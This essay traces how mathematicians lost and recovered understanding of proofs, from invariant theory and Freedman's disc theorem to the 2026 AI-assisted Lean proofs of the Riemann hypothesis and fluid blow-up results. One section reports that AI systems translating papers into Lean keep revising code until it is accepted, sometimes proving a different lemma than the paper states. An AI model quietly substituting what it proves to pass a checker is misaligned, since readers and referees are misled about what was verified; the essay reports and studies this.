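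AI systems learn largely from written work, so they miss what it leaves out. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of research on solid materials for batteries. Chemists in that field know which published recipes tend to produce impurities, which measurements reflect the shape of the sample, and which materials several groups have tried and abandoned. Little of this knowledge reaches the journals, so a model would not learn it by training on more of them.

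Some of this knowledge is unwritten only because nobody publishes failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed chemical reactions. The model then did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Laboratories could therefore recover some of this knowledge by keeping and sharing better records, though the records would not capture what chemists notice but cannot describe.

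Bisht and colleagues regard mathematics as an easier case because a proof assistant returns a detailed error within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches to a theorem and identify the ones that fail without human help. Human mathematicians would learn from those failures only if the company recorded and released them.

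## Mathematical theories that died, and some that were rescued

Mathematicians have lost or nearly lost their understanding of several published theories, all of which were the work of people, not machines. This happened even though publication should preserve a proof better than it preserves the design of a laser, since a proof needs no rare materials or apparatus.

### Invariant theory

Replacing $x$ with $x + 1$ in the quadratic $x^2 + 6x + 5$ gives $x^2 + 8x + 12$. The coefficients change, but $b^2 - 4ac$ is 16 both times. Mathematicians call such a quantity an invariant. In the 19th century Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester in Britain and Paul Gordan in Germany worked out invariants for much more complicated expressions. They wanted to know whether a finite list of basic invariants always generates all the others. Gordan proved in 1868 that it does for expressions in two variables,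 using a method that could produce the list. In 1890 David Hilbert proved it for any number of variables, without producing a list.

Many mathematicians thought that Hilbert had killed invariant theory by solving its main problem. The sociologist Charles Fisher argued in *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966) that it died because it ran out of students. His companion study, *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), uses the biographies of specialists in Britain, America and Germany. It points out that mathematicians could always dispute whether the theory was important or merely laborious, and that such a dispute ends only when one side disappears.

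Hilbert's theorem cannot be the whole explanation, because some specialists carried on for decades. Herbert Turnbull, one of the last, was born in 1885 and lived until 1961. Fisher also compares the case with mathematical logic, where logicians found other questions and continued after Kurt Gödel proved that Hilbert's goal of establishing the consistency and completeness of mathematics was unattainable. Invariant theorists had more trouble keeping a school together, partly because a mathematics professor's successor often works on something quite different.

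However, biographies cannot show which came first, the shortage of students or the theory's decline. Students may have stayed away because they thought Hilbert had left them little to do. The theory was also revived in 1965, a year before Fisher described its death, when David Mumford published *Geometric Invariant Theory*, which used Hilbert's ideas to classify geometric shapes. By then few people could calculate as the old specialists had, but Hilbert's papers were still readable, and Mumford had a new problem to apply them to.

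### Thurston's two fields

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together like stripes in a fabric. The surface of a doughnut divides into circles, but the surface of a ball does not, because circles of latitude shrink to points at the poles. One can predict this by cutting the surface into polygons and counting corners minus edges plus faces. The answer is always 2 for a ball and 0 for a doughnut. Higher-dimensional spaces have a similar number. In 1976 William Thurston proved that any finite space without an edge whose number is 0 has a foliation with layers one dimension lower than the space itself.

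Between about 1970 and 1975, Thurston solved all the major open problems about foliations. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos write in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) that this eventually led to the disappearance of a strong research group at Orsay, near Paris. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston recalls mathematicians advising one another to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying it. Twenty years later, he thought that few people understood the subject as well as its experts had in the 1970s.

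Thurston thought the field still had good questions, and he blamed its stagnation on his papers, which were terse and assumed a background that newcomers did not have. They also contained cryptic remarks, such as that a certain invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He had supposed that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject and to get credit for proving something themselves. In his 1976 paper, he had called for further work by more geometric methods, because his own method made the foliations hard to picture. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos agree that the field stagnated, though mathematicians have since revived some of its problems.

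Thurston behaved differently in his next subject, the shapes of three-dimensional spaces. Every finite surface without an edge can have one of three uniform geometries: curved like a ball, flat, or curved like a saddle. He conjectured that there is a standard way to cut every such three-dimensional space into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. This geometrization conjecture includes the Poincaré conjecture, that such a space is a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

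William Thurston proved the geometrization conjecture for a large class of spaces, but put most of his effort into teaching the ideas behind it. Every couple of months he sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring and that their seminar had just spent three weeks on one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and for other parts the reverse was true. He also delayed publishing some theorems he knew how to prove, which left room for others to get credit. By 1994 the subject was thriving, and other people had found their own proofs of his theorem.

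The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn were less impressed. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) quotes their complaint that Thurston had given "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never fully published the proof. Thurston replied that he had written papers with the substantive parts of the proof and received almost no feedback on them. Mathematicians mostly wanted to learn how he thought, and he expected the general conjecture to need a different proof anyway. In 2002 Grigori Perelman proved it with a different method, begun by Richard Hamilton. As Klainerman explains, the method uses an equation to make the geometry of a space evolve towards a standard form.

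Thurston's comparison of the two fields relies on his own recollection. Geometrization also had a famous unsolved conjecture for newcomers to work on, while Thurston had already solved the most famous problems about foliations. His teaching probably helped geometrization, but the same approach might not have saved foliations.

### Freedman's discs

Mathematicians also ask Poincaré's question about four-dimensional spaces. Michael Freedman answered it in 1981 by finding a way to pull surfaces apart. In a simpler version, two curves on a sheet of paper cross twice and enclose a small disc between the crossings. Sliding one curve across the disc removes both crossings. In four dimensions the disc may cross itself, which blocks the move. A second disc can remove that crossing, but it may cross itself too, and so on forever. Andrew Casson had studied these infinite towers of discs in the 1970s.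 Freedman proved that such a tower is equivalent to an ordinary disc. He built both from the same pieces, apart from some gaps, and showed that the gaps made no difference.

According to Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021), Freedman presented the proof in August 1981 to about ten leading mathematicians, who were baffled. His older colleague Robert Edwards had received a 20-page handwritten outline just as he was leaving another meeting. The topologist Robion Kirby recalled, when interviewing him, that Edwards had hardly had time to look at it. Several experts stayed for about a week to test the argument and agreed that it was correct, according to the Simons Foundation's *Michael Freedman* (2013).

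A journal then asked Edwards to referee the 50-page paper. He was writing a page of dense notes for every page of the proof, and the editors kept telephoning. He eventually assured them that the paper was correct, although he had not had time to check it fully. The paper appeared in 1982, still an outline and full of misprints. Freedman moved on to other work and stopped lecturing on the proof. In 1990 he and Quinn published a book on it, but the book assumed background knowledge that almost nobody had.

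People who knew Freedman or one of his pupils could still learn the proof. Others treated the theorem as a black box and used it to prove many further results. Younger mathematicians increasingly avoided the area, and Freedman later said "no one under 40 years old knew the proof".

Peter Teichner, who had learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, organised the rescue. In 2013 he arranged for Freedman to give a semester of video lectures to 50 young mathematicians at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. Stefan Behrens led the effort to turn the lectures into notes. Mark Powell, Behrens and others gave a new lecture series based on the notes in 2016 and kept adding details. In 2021 Behrens, Powell, Boldizsár Kalmár, Min Hoon Kim and Arunima Ray published *The Disc Embedding Theorem*, a book of almost 500 pages with contributions from 20 authors. It summarises the proof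 at increasing levels of detail, teaches the older topology that Freedman had relied on, and corrects a few errors in his 1982 paper.

The theorem was perhaps not as close to being lost as this story suggests. *Freedman's Hard Decomposition Theorem* mentions several other written treatments, including two generalizations by Ric Ancel and a good sketch by Larry Siebenmann. But Teichner says that people who went back to the written sources could not learn the proof from them. The book should make the proof much easier to learn, and several of its contributors have already used what they learned to prove new results.

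### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that can be performed one after another. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The six rotations of a hexagon break down into a group of two and a group of three, while the five rotations of a pentagon do not break down. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. All but 26 belong to one of three broad families, and the largest of those 26 has about $8 \times 10^{53}$ elements. The hard part was proving that the list is complete.

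More than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, mostly between 1950 and the early 1980s, in about 500 articles totaling 10,000 to 15,000 pages. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein proposed a plan that divided the remaining work into cases, and then kept track of who was doing what. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) stresses how much the work also depended on meetings. The US Air Force paid $133,500, about $1.3 million in 2025 money, for a year of group theory at Princeton in 1968–69. Soviet mathematicians published many relevant papers, but in a preliminary search Remmert and Waldecker found hardly any references across the Iron Curtain. Language and politics may explain some of this, but the lack of references suggests that publication does little for a field when people cannot meet.

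Gorenstein declared the proof finished in 1981. But one large case remained incomplete until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a two-volume proof of it. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FormaTheoria* that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another case that everyone had missed.

Gorenstein recognised that the published proof was a mess. In 1982 he, Richard Lyons and Solomon began a "second-generation" proof, which was to be better organised and only 3,000 to 4,000 pages long. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died. By 2015, six of a projected ten or eleven volumes were out, and perhaps only four living people understood the whole proof: Solomon, 66, Smith, 67, Lyons, 70, and Aschbacher, 71 (Scientific American, 2015). Smith said that they could die, retire or forget it.

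Most young mathematicians thought the job was done and wanted to work on something new. Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, was one of the few who joined, after taking a class with Solomon. The tenth volume came out in 2023, and in August 2026 Nie and colleagues described the programme as ongoing.

Two months later the company Axiom Math released a complete formal proof of the classification. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The formal proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong.

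The Chinese news outlet Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the mistake came from a 1986 argument by John Walter, and that Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon to repair it using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. If so, the error went unnoticed for 40 years in a subject with very few readers, and Solomon helped repair it 50 years after developing the theory.

The formal proof should end most doubts that the classification is correct. It does much less to make the argument understandable. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the first-generation proof, so it does not replace the shorter account that Lyons, Solomon and their collaborators have been writing. But the project also published a map of how the results depend on one another, which could help a newcomer start learning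 the proof.

### Fifty years of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering one with the fewest countries. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, and each country is given a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours, the scores add up to 12. Some country must therefore have a positive score, which means it has at most five neighbours.

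Suppose some maps need more than four colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If one of its countries had three neighbours, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in the spare colour. The map would then need only four colours, so it can't contain such a country. In 1879 Alfred Kempe found a way to deal with four neighbours by swapping colours, and thought he had also dealt with five. Percy Heawood found the mistake in the five-neighbour case 11 years later.

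Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the argument in 1976 by splitting the hard case into nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries. They moved the scores between neighbours by fixed rules, which kept the total at 12, and showed that at least one of the arrangements must appear. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to check that none of them could appear in the smallest bad map.

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check this proof, gave up, and decided it would be easier to write their own. Their version, published in 1997, uses the same approach with only 633 arrangements, and 32 rules for moving scores instead of more than 300, but it still needs a computer. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in 2005, so there is now little reason to worry about a bug in the earlier programs. A person can't read and check any of these proofs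 as a whole, and by 2025 nobody had published an accepted proof that a person could. Thurston thought the controversy over the 1976 proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and arose because people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why.

Mathematicians kept working on graph theory, the study of networks, after the theorem was proved, whereas they had largely left foliations after Thurston's results. Moving scores between neighbours, which mathematicians call discharging, became a standard way to prove other results about colouring. Researchers also used the theorem without relying on the details of its proof. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the theorem to networks that cannot be drawn on a flat sheet without crossings.

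A field can continue for decades with an important proof that no person can fully check. But graph theory also grew for other reasons, including its uses in computing, and nobody knows whether a short proof of the four-color theorem would have led to better ideas. The field had to absorb only one such theorem, while people still found and explained nearly all of its other results. Appel and Haken also understood their own strategy, so others could learn discharging from them. Galois eventually gave a better explanation of Abel's result, but other opaque proofs may never get one. After half a century, the proof of the four-color theorem had become shorter and more certain, but it still had no better explanation.

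### Conditions for a rescue

Living experts made recovery much easier. Teichner could ask Freedman to explain the proof again 32 years after Freedman found it. Someone with only the 1982 paper would have filled its gaps much more slowly. But mathematics depends less on living experts than kayak-making does. Mumford could take up Hilbert's ideas more than 20 years after Hilbert's death because Hilbert had written them down well enough for a good reader to use.

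Experts can pass on a proof only if somebody wants to learn it, and ambitious students have little reason to learn a proof that everyone already accepts. Thurston dealt with this by leaving theorems for others to prove. *The Disc Embedding Theorem* devotes one of its parts to open problems that readers can now attack. The second-generation classification offers less of this kind of reward, which may help explain why it has taken more than 40 years.

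A theorem can be useful without drawing people to its proof. Topologists could use Freedman's theorem for decades without understanding why it was true. They needed the proof only when they wanted to adapt its methods or became uneasy about relying on something they could not check. A formal proof removes much of that unease, so fields that have one will depend more on the wish to adapt methods to get people to learn proofs.

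Rescues also take a lot of paid time. Nobody has published how many hours the book on Freedman's theorem took, but if its 20 contributors spent an average of three months each, the total was five working years. If each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 needed a tenth as much, they would take mathematicians about 360 working years. Most of those papers will not deserve the effort, but somebody has to understand them a little to decide which ones do.

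## Mathematics in 2026: correct proofs that people are still trying to read

It took more than 30 years for a team to organise an effort to preserve understanding of Michael Freedman's proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped to settle several famous problems in under three months, and mathematicians began trying to explain some of the proofs within days. The largest of these is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

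### Seventeen million lines

A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a number $x$. Its error depends on the zeta function, which extends the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ to complex values of $s$. If the function is never zero when the real part of $s$ is above $c$, the error is at most about $x^c$, ignoring smaller factors. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that $c$ can be as low as $1/2$. If he is right, the formula gets roughly the first half of the digits right for very large $x$. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

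On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge considered them unreadable and published only the code and a short note, in which he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

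Checking the proof took about a day, and the volunteers who did it didn't need to know what a zeta function is. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled every file by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Sutherland records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independently written checker then accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. By the time the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, dozens of people had compiled it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, which removed most of the risk of an error in the statement. The proof also passed two checkers that have been formally proved reliable.

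Alpöge did describe the idea, which descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That simpler problem involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose we can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution, as $(x-2)^{10}$ has at 2. A polynomial cannot have more zeros, counted with multiplicity, than its degree, so there are at most 100 solutions.

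Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers, because that would require something like differentiating them. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. To study the primes up to $X$, the chain would have about $\sqrt{X}$ links, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

Specialists could not make sense of the full outline. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Mathematicians normally start to believe a long proof because the outline is convincing, then check the details. Here they knew every detail was correct before they could follow the outline.

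### From code to explanation

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide covers only the original zeta function. He wrote it with three AI systems and aimed for the style of classical number theory.

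The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two smaller estimates that it proves using published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof makes it likely that these hypotheses, or something close to them, are true, but readers still have no complete written argument for them.

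The guide gave readers a place to start, though it did not make the theorem any more certain. A specialist could pick one of the thirteen hypotheses and try to prove it. The guide also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released a far shorter version, rewritten with Claude's help. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000. Rubinstein and Sutherland had little trouble checking the compact edition, which had passed six checkers by the next day. Mathematicians now had a shorter proof to rely on, although they already had little doubt about the theorem.

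The rewriting did more for people who want to read the proof. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 working years to read, the readable edition about five months and the compact one about five weeks. These times are optimistic, because understanding a line of Lean often takes longer than ten seconds. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so length alone doesn't show how difficult a proof is. But one person could now study the whole argument, and Alpöge had been right to expect that someone would simplify it quickly.

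Four days later Axiom Math extended the method. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) covers number systems such as the set of numbers $a + b\sqrt{2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are fractions. It summarises the method much more conventionally than Alpöge did. The proof bounds a determinant from above and below. The main terms of the two bounds agree, which leaves a one-sided estimate for a sum over primes, and a theorem of Edmund Landau then rules out the unwanted zeros. The paper takes three results from the literature, and Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from them.

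This paper lists only Axiom Math, a company that uses AI systems to find and check proofs, as its author. If a person had adapted the proof to a new setting within nine days, that would be good evidence that they understood it. As it is, the paper shows that the method can be extended, but not whether anyone could have extended it unaided.

On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre. The turnout is little evidence of how much they understood, but it shows that many people are interested in the proof, whereas efforts to rescue older proofs often stalled because few people wanted to learn them.

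The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people to need years to distil its ideas, as Torres reports. Two weeks after the proof's release, the hypothesis was about as certain as a theorem can be, but the most detailed written guide to the proof still had thirteen gaps.

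### A readable proof with problems

On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written the draft without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, he added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

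For that evening, mathematicians had a correct proof that nobody could read and a readable one that apparently had gaps. The speed of the reports also shows AI helping with criticism, an ability that Heidari and Mohseni fear people will lose. Readers still had to decide whether the reported problems were real, and a problem in a long draft may be repairable.

### Three proofs in order of digestion

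Alpöge also contributed to two other proofs that came out on 20 November, both about fluids. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations include it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

Earlier that year, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI to find a blow-up for the Euler equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They could verify the proof in Lean, but Buckmaster told Scientific American that the AI's English explanation was barely readable. They began working through it step by step and rewriting it for other researchers.

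Tao said the pair had spent several weeks on this when outside events forced them to publish far earlier than planned. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, gives the date as 7 September, the night before OpenAI announced its own result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which also includes an external force. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour about the pair. Without this competition, they would probably have spent some more weeks on explanation before publishing.

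Tao learned the main ideas of the Euler proof from Buckmaster by phone, and called this a refreshing change from communicating through AI. The proof starts with a flow and adds a small, local disturbance that varies rapidly. The flow amplifies the disturbance exponentially but is hardly affected by it. Adding finer and finer disturbances at the right moments leads to the blow-up. Someone who knew the field could evidently grasp this in one conversation, much as the laser builders learned what the journals had left out.

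Nobody could get a similar overview by reading everything OpenAI's agents wrote. By the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, on the way to the Navier–Stokes result. Reading that much text at a typical speed would take more than 3,000 working years. Writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17 hours. Publishing the whole search, including its false starts, would help people only if someone or something first picked out the useful parts.

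The November proofs of Euler and Navier-Stokes singularities involve no outside force on the fluid. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's three results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu, came first because it had a paper that people could read.

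The Navier–Stokes proof came next. Tao found its paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had thought this route might work, but the paper still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

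All three results had formal proofs, so the ranking measures something that Lean does not check. The ranking also fits the amount of human work behind each explanation, since the authors had been rewriting their fluid proofs since the summer. But the Riemann proof also uses far more mathematics, and three examples are too few to separate the two possible causes.

Tao found it encouraging that people can ask a human author about the Riemann proof. They have nobody to ask about the papers that OpenAI signs as a company. But Alpöge says that Claude is the expert on some parts of the proof and he is not, so people will sometimes have to ask Claude.

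Quanta Magazine describes a similar situation with another of Alpöge's 2026 results, a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a clearer version of the argument and did enough of the calculations to be convinced. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that this gave the community confidence in the statement, but that people had only begun to understand the argument and how it relates to the formal proof.

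### When the paper and the code disagree

OpenAI published a long written proof of its September Navier–Stokes result together with the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they use different arguments in places.

One lemma concerns a function on a square whose opposite edges are joined. Its proof must reverse differentiation in a fixed direction. To control $m$ derivatives of the resulting function, the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of the original, while the closest lemma in the Lean code uses $m+5$.

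The difference comes from an infinite sum over waves of different frequencies. A wave of frequency $k$ contributes at most about $1/|k|^3$ in the paper and about $1/|k|^4$ in the code. Both sums are finite, since in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The functions are infinitely differentiable, so needing one more derivative probably does no harm to the main theorem. But Lean has checked only the weaker lemma, so anyone who later uses the paper's stronger version would be relying on its written proof alone.

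The other example concerns the fluid's pressure in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean code uses the gradient of the velocity instead and reaches a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues accept the theorem and do not claim the written proof is wrong, but they want referees to examine it like any other proof. The mismatches arise because an AI system asked to turn a paper into Lean keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. If a step in the paper is wrong or awkward, the easiest way to get the code accepted may be to prove something else.

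They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result covers all possible texts and doesn't show how often translation fails on a carefully written paper. The practical prospects look better, because when they asked a version of GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found each of these two in a little over three minutes, although confirming them by hand took much longer.

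As Torres points out, the Riemann proof didn't have this problem at first because there was no written version. But the problem will arise as people write one. If Rubinstein or someone else finishes a readable guide, referees will have to check its arguments separately, even though nobody doubts the theorem.

### The October release

OpenAI released most of its results in a single batch on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results. A week earlier, Huiberts's *This is normal bad work* (2026) counted 372, in 719 PDFs. The later figure seems better, though the difference is unimportant. With about two papers per result, the models' total working time was nearer 1,100 hours than 2,200.

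OpenAI presented the release as a way of sharing AI's progress in mathematics and named no human authors. When Quanta asked about the lack of named authors on one of the papers, a spokesperson called it "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, thinks the papers were really a by-product of OpenAI testing its models.

Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it. They should say which steps are new and which are well known, and if earlier authors explained an important idea badly, they should explain it better. The release failed by this standard. Huiberts complains of missing credit, promised code that never appeared, serious errors and proofs that are extremely hard to follow. A journal would have sent such papers back for revision.

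This is a stronger complaint than one about bad writing, because OpenAI also affected other people's work. Some of its customers had already found some of the results with ChatGPT and were writing them up properly, but they had less to gain by finishing once OpenAI had published. The volunteers who were formalising Viazovska's sphere packing results had the same experience.

Huiberts also says that experts would soon have found similar results anyway, and that the release was normal for the technology that would be available two months later. The batch included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis within seven weeks, which makes Huiberts's view more plausible than it first seemed. But Alpöge says he benefited from OpenAI's results, so the release may have contributed to the proof. This counts against Huiberts's further claim that the papers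 set the literature back.

Mathematicians soon began to repair the papers. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve the explanations and add missing citations, and asked for reviewers who know each subject. The project gives beginners a useful task, but volunteers are doing, for little credit, work that a human author would normally have done before publishing. In November, according to Torres, many of the results with Lean code had still not been through all the tests that Kevin Buzzard recommends, so part of the backlog was at the checking stage.

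### Proofs that experts absorbed quickly

The best-known result in the October batch went much better. It proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of the line $\operatorname{Re}(s) = c$ for some $c$ below 1, though $c$ may be well above $1/2$. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that this weaker statement gives the vast majority of the consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis.

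Thirteen days after the release, Quanta reported that human experts had worked through the proof. They found that it introduced no new concepts but combined well-known ideas in a surprising way. Some of the techniques came from Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among those studying it. Few machine proofs will have such well-prepared readers, and most of the other results in the batch presumably went unread for longer or are still unread.

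Others soon improved on results of this kind. On 12 October, Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026) ruled out zeros to the right of $1 - 1/6000$ for a large family of functions. Earlier work had reached $1 - 1/1{,}000{,}000$ for a narrower family. By the end of November, Thorner and Cureton had lowered the bound to $31/32$ for functions that Axiom needed. Thorner used Axiom's AI system to generate and verify the October proofs, and reported that the hardest part was formalising an older theory by Kazhdan and Patterson. This is more encouraging than a company releasing proofs under its own name, because a person chose the question, signed the paper and told readers where the difficulty was.

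Tao's posts on Siegel zeros show another way of using AI to understand proofs. Siegel zeros are hypothetical zeros very close to 1, and are connected to an old question about factorisation. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but if one also allows $\sqrt{-5}$, 6 is both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. Factorisation stays unique if 5 is replaced by any of nine values, the largest of which is 163. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there is at most one more such value. A very large tenth value would produce a Siegel zero.

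Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth value. Dorian Goldfeld's 1976 method showed only that a tenth value could be no larger than $e^{7000}$, a number with about 3,000 digits. Joseph Oesterlé later reduced this bound to $e^{55}$, which has 24 digits.

In October 2026 mathematicians had several new ways to rule out Siegel zeros. OpenAI had quietly included one among its results, by Alpöge's account. Tao published a sketch of such a proof on 19 October, and the next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026), he proposed comparing the arguments by using AI to work out how large a tenth value each one still allows, without using Heegner's method. The calculation is tedious for a person, and the answers would show which arrangement of the ideas is strongest.

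AI systems produced at least some of the new arguments, and Tao wanted them to also do the routine calculations that would help people compare those arguments. He described the aim as improving human understanding instead of replacing it. The challenge may not have taught anyone much yet, but it would be easy to try with other groups of machine proofs.

Outside researchers also re-proved a faster method of multiplying matrices that OpenAI published in October, as Andreas Maier reported in November. With the method taught in schools, doubling the size of two matrices multiplies the work by 8. For very large matrices, the best earlier methods reduced that factor to about 5.2, and the new one reduces it to about 4.8. The re-proving is good evidence of understanding only if people, not another AI system, did most of it.

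### Whether a solution can spoil a problem

On 3 September, a few days before the first fluid proofs appeared, Tao warned that an AI solution could contaminate the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters can already calculate how fluids move and know roughly where their methods fail, so a proof that some peculiar flow blows up would hardly change their work. Mathematicians would benefit mostly from the methods that people develop while working towards a solution.

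If a machine solves the problem in a way that nobody can follow, mathematicians lose the chance to solve it first and don't learn the methods. A student also has less reason to spend five years on a question with a known answer. Tao had hoped that people would use AI both to solve the problem and to prepare the next round of work.

The history of foliations makes this worry plausible. Students left the field after Thurston solved its main problems, even though he was human and published his proofs. Graph theory, however, continued to flourish after the four-colour theorem was proved. Solving a problem is perhaps more likely to harm a field when the field depends heavily on that problem and the solution offers nothing that others can reuse.

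Later work on the fluid equations was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's solution used an outside force, which left open the harder question of what happens without one. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working, and by 20 November they had proved blow-up without a force, using a strategy that other experts recognised. But they had started before OpenAI's announcement and already knew the subject well, so their persistence doesn't show that a newcomer would choose the problem now that no equally famous version remains.

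A better counterexample comes from number theory. Alpöge says he recognised OpenAI's argument about Siegel zeros as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Finding a way to add multiplicity then became the central idea of the Riemann proof. Alpöge had taken an idea from a machine's result and used it on a harder problem, which Tao feared people would stop doing. However, he had been preparing for the Riemann hypothesis since his student days and had one of the strongest AI models to help him.

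Alpöge also described the proof as the loss of a guiding light, which is close to Tao's worry. Many number theorists learned their subject partly because they hoped to understand the Riemann hypothesis. Some may now work just as hard to understand its proof. Universities will know more once they see which subjects their next few cohorts of doctoral students choose.

### The limits of a short record

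The autumn's events show that, on a large scale, proofs can be verified before people understand them. Volunteers verified the Riemann proof in a day, and two weeks later people were still working out why the result is true. It is not yet clear whether this gap will last, since experts have often taken years to absorb a difficult proof by another person.

The most visible cases are unusual. Hundreds of people will try to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some will probably succeed. If understanding is disappearing, this is more likely to happen with results that interest perhaps five specialists. To find out, one could choose 30 of the 377 October results at random and check each year whether anyone outside OpenAI can explain each proof and adapt it to a slightly different problem.

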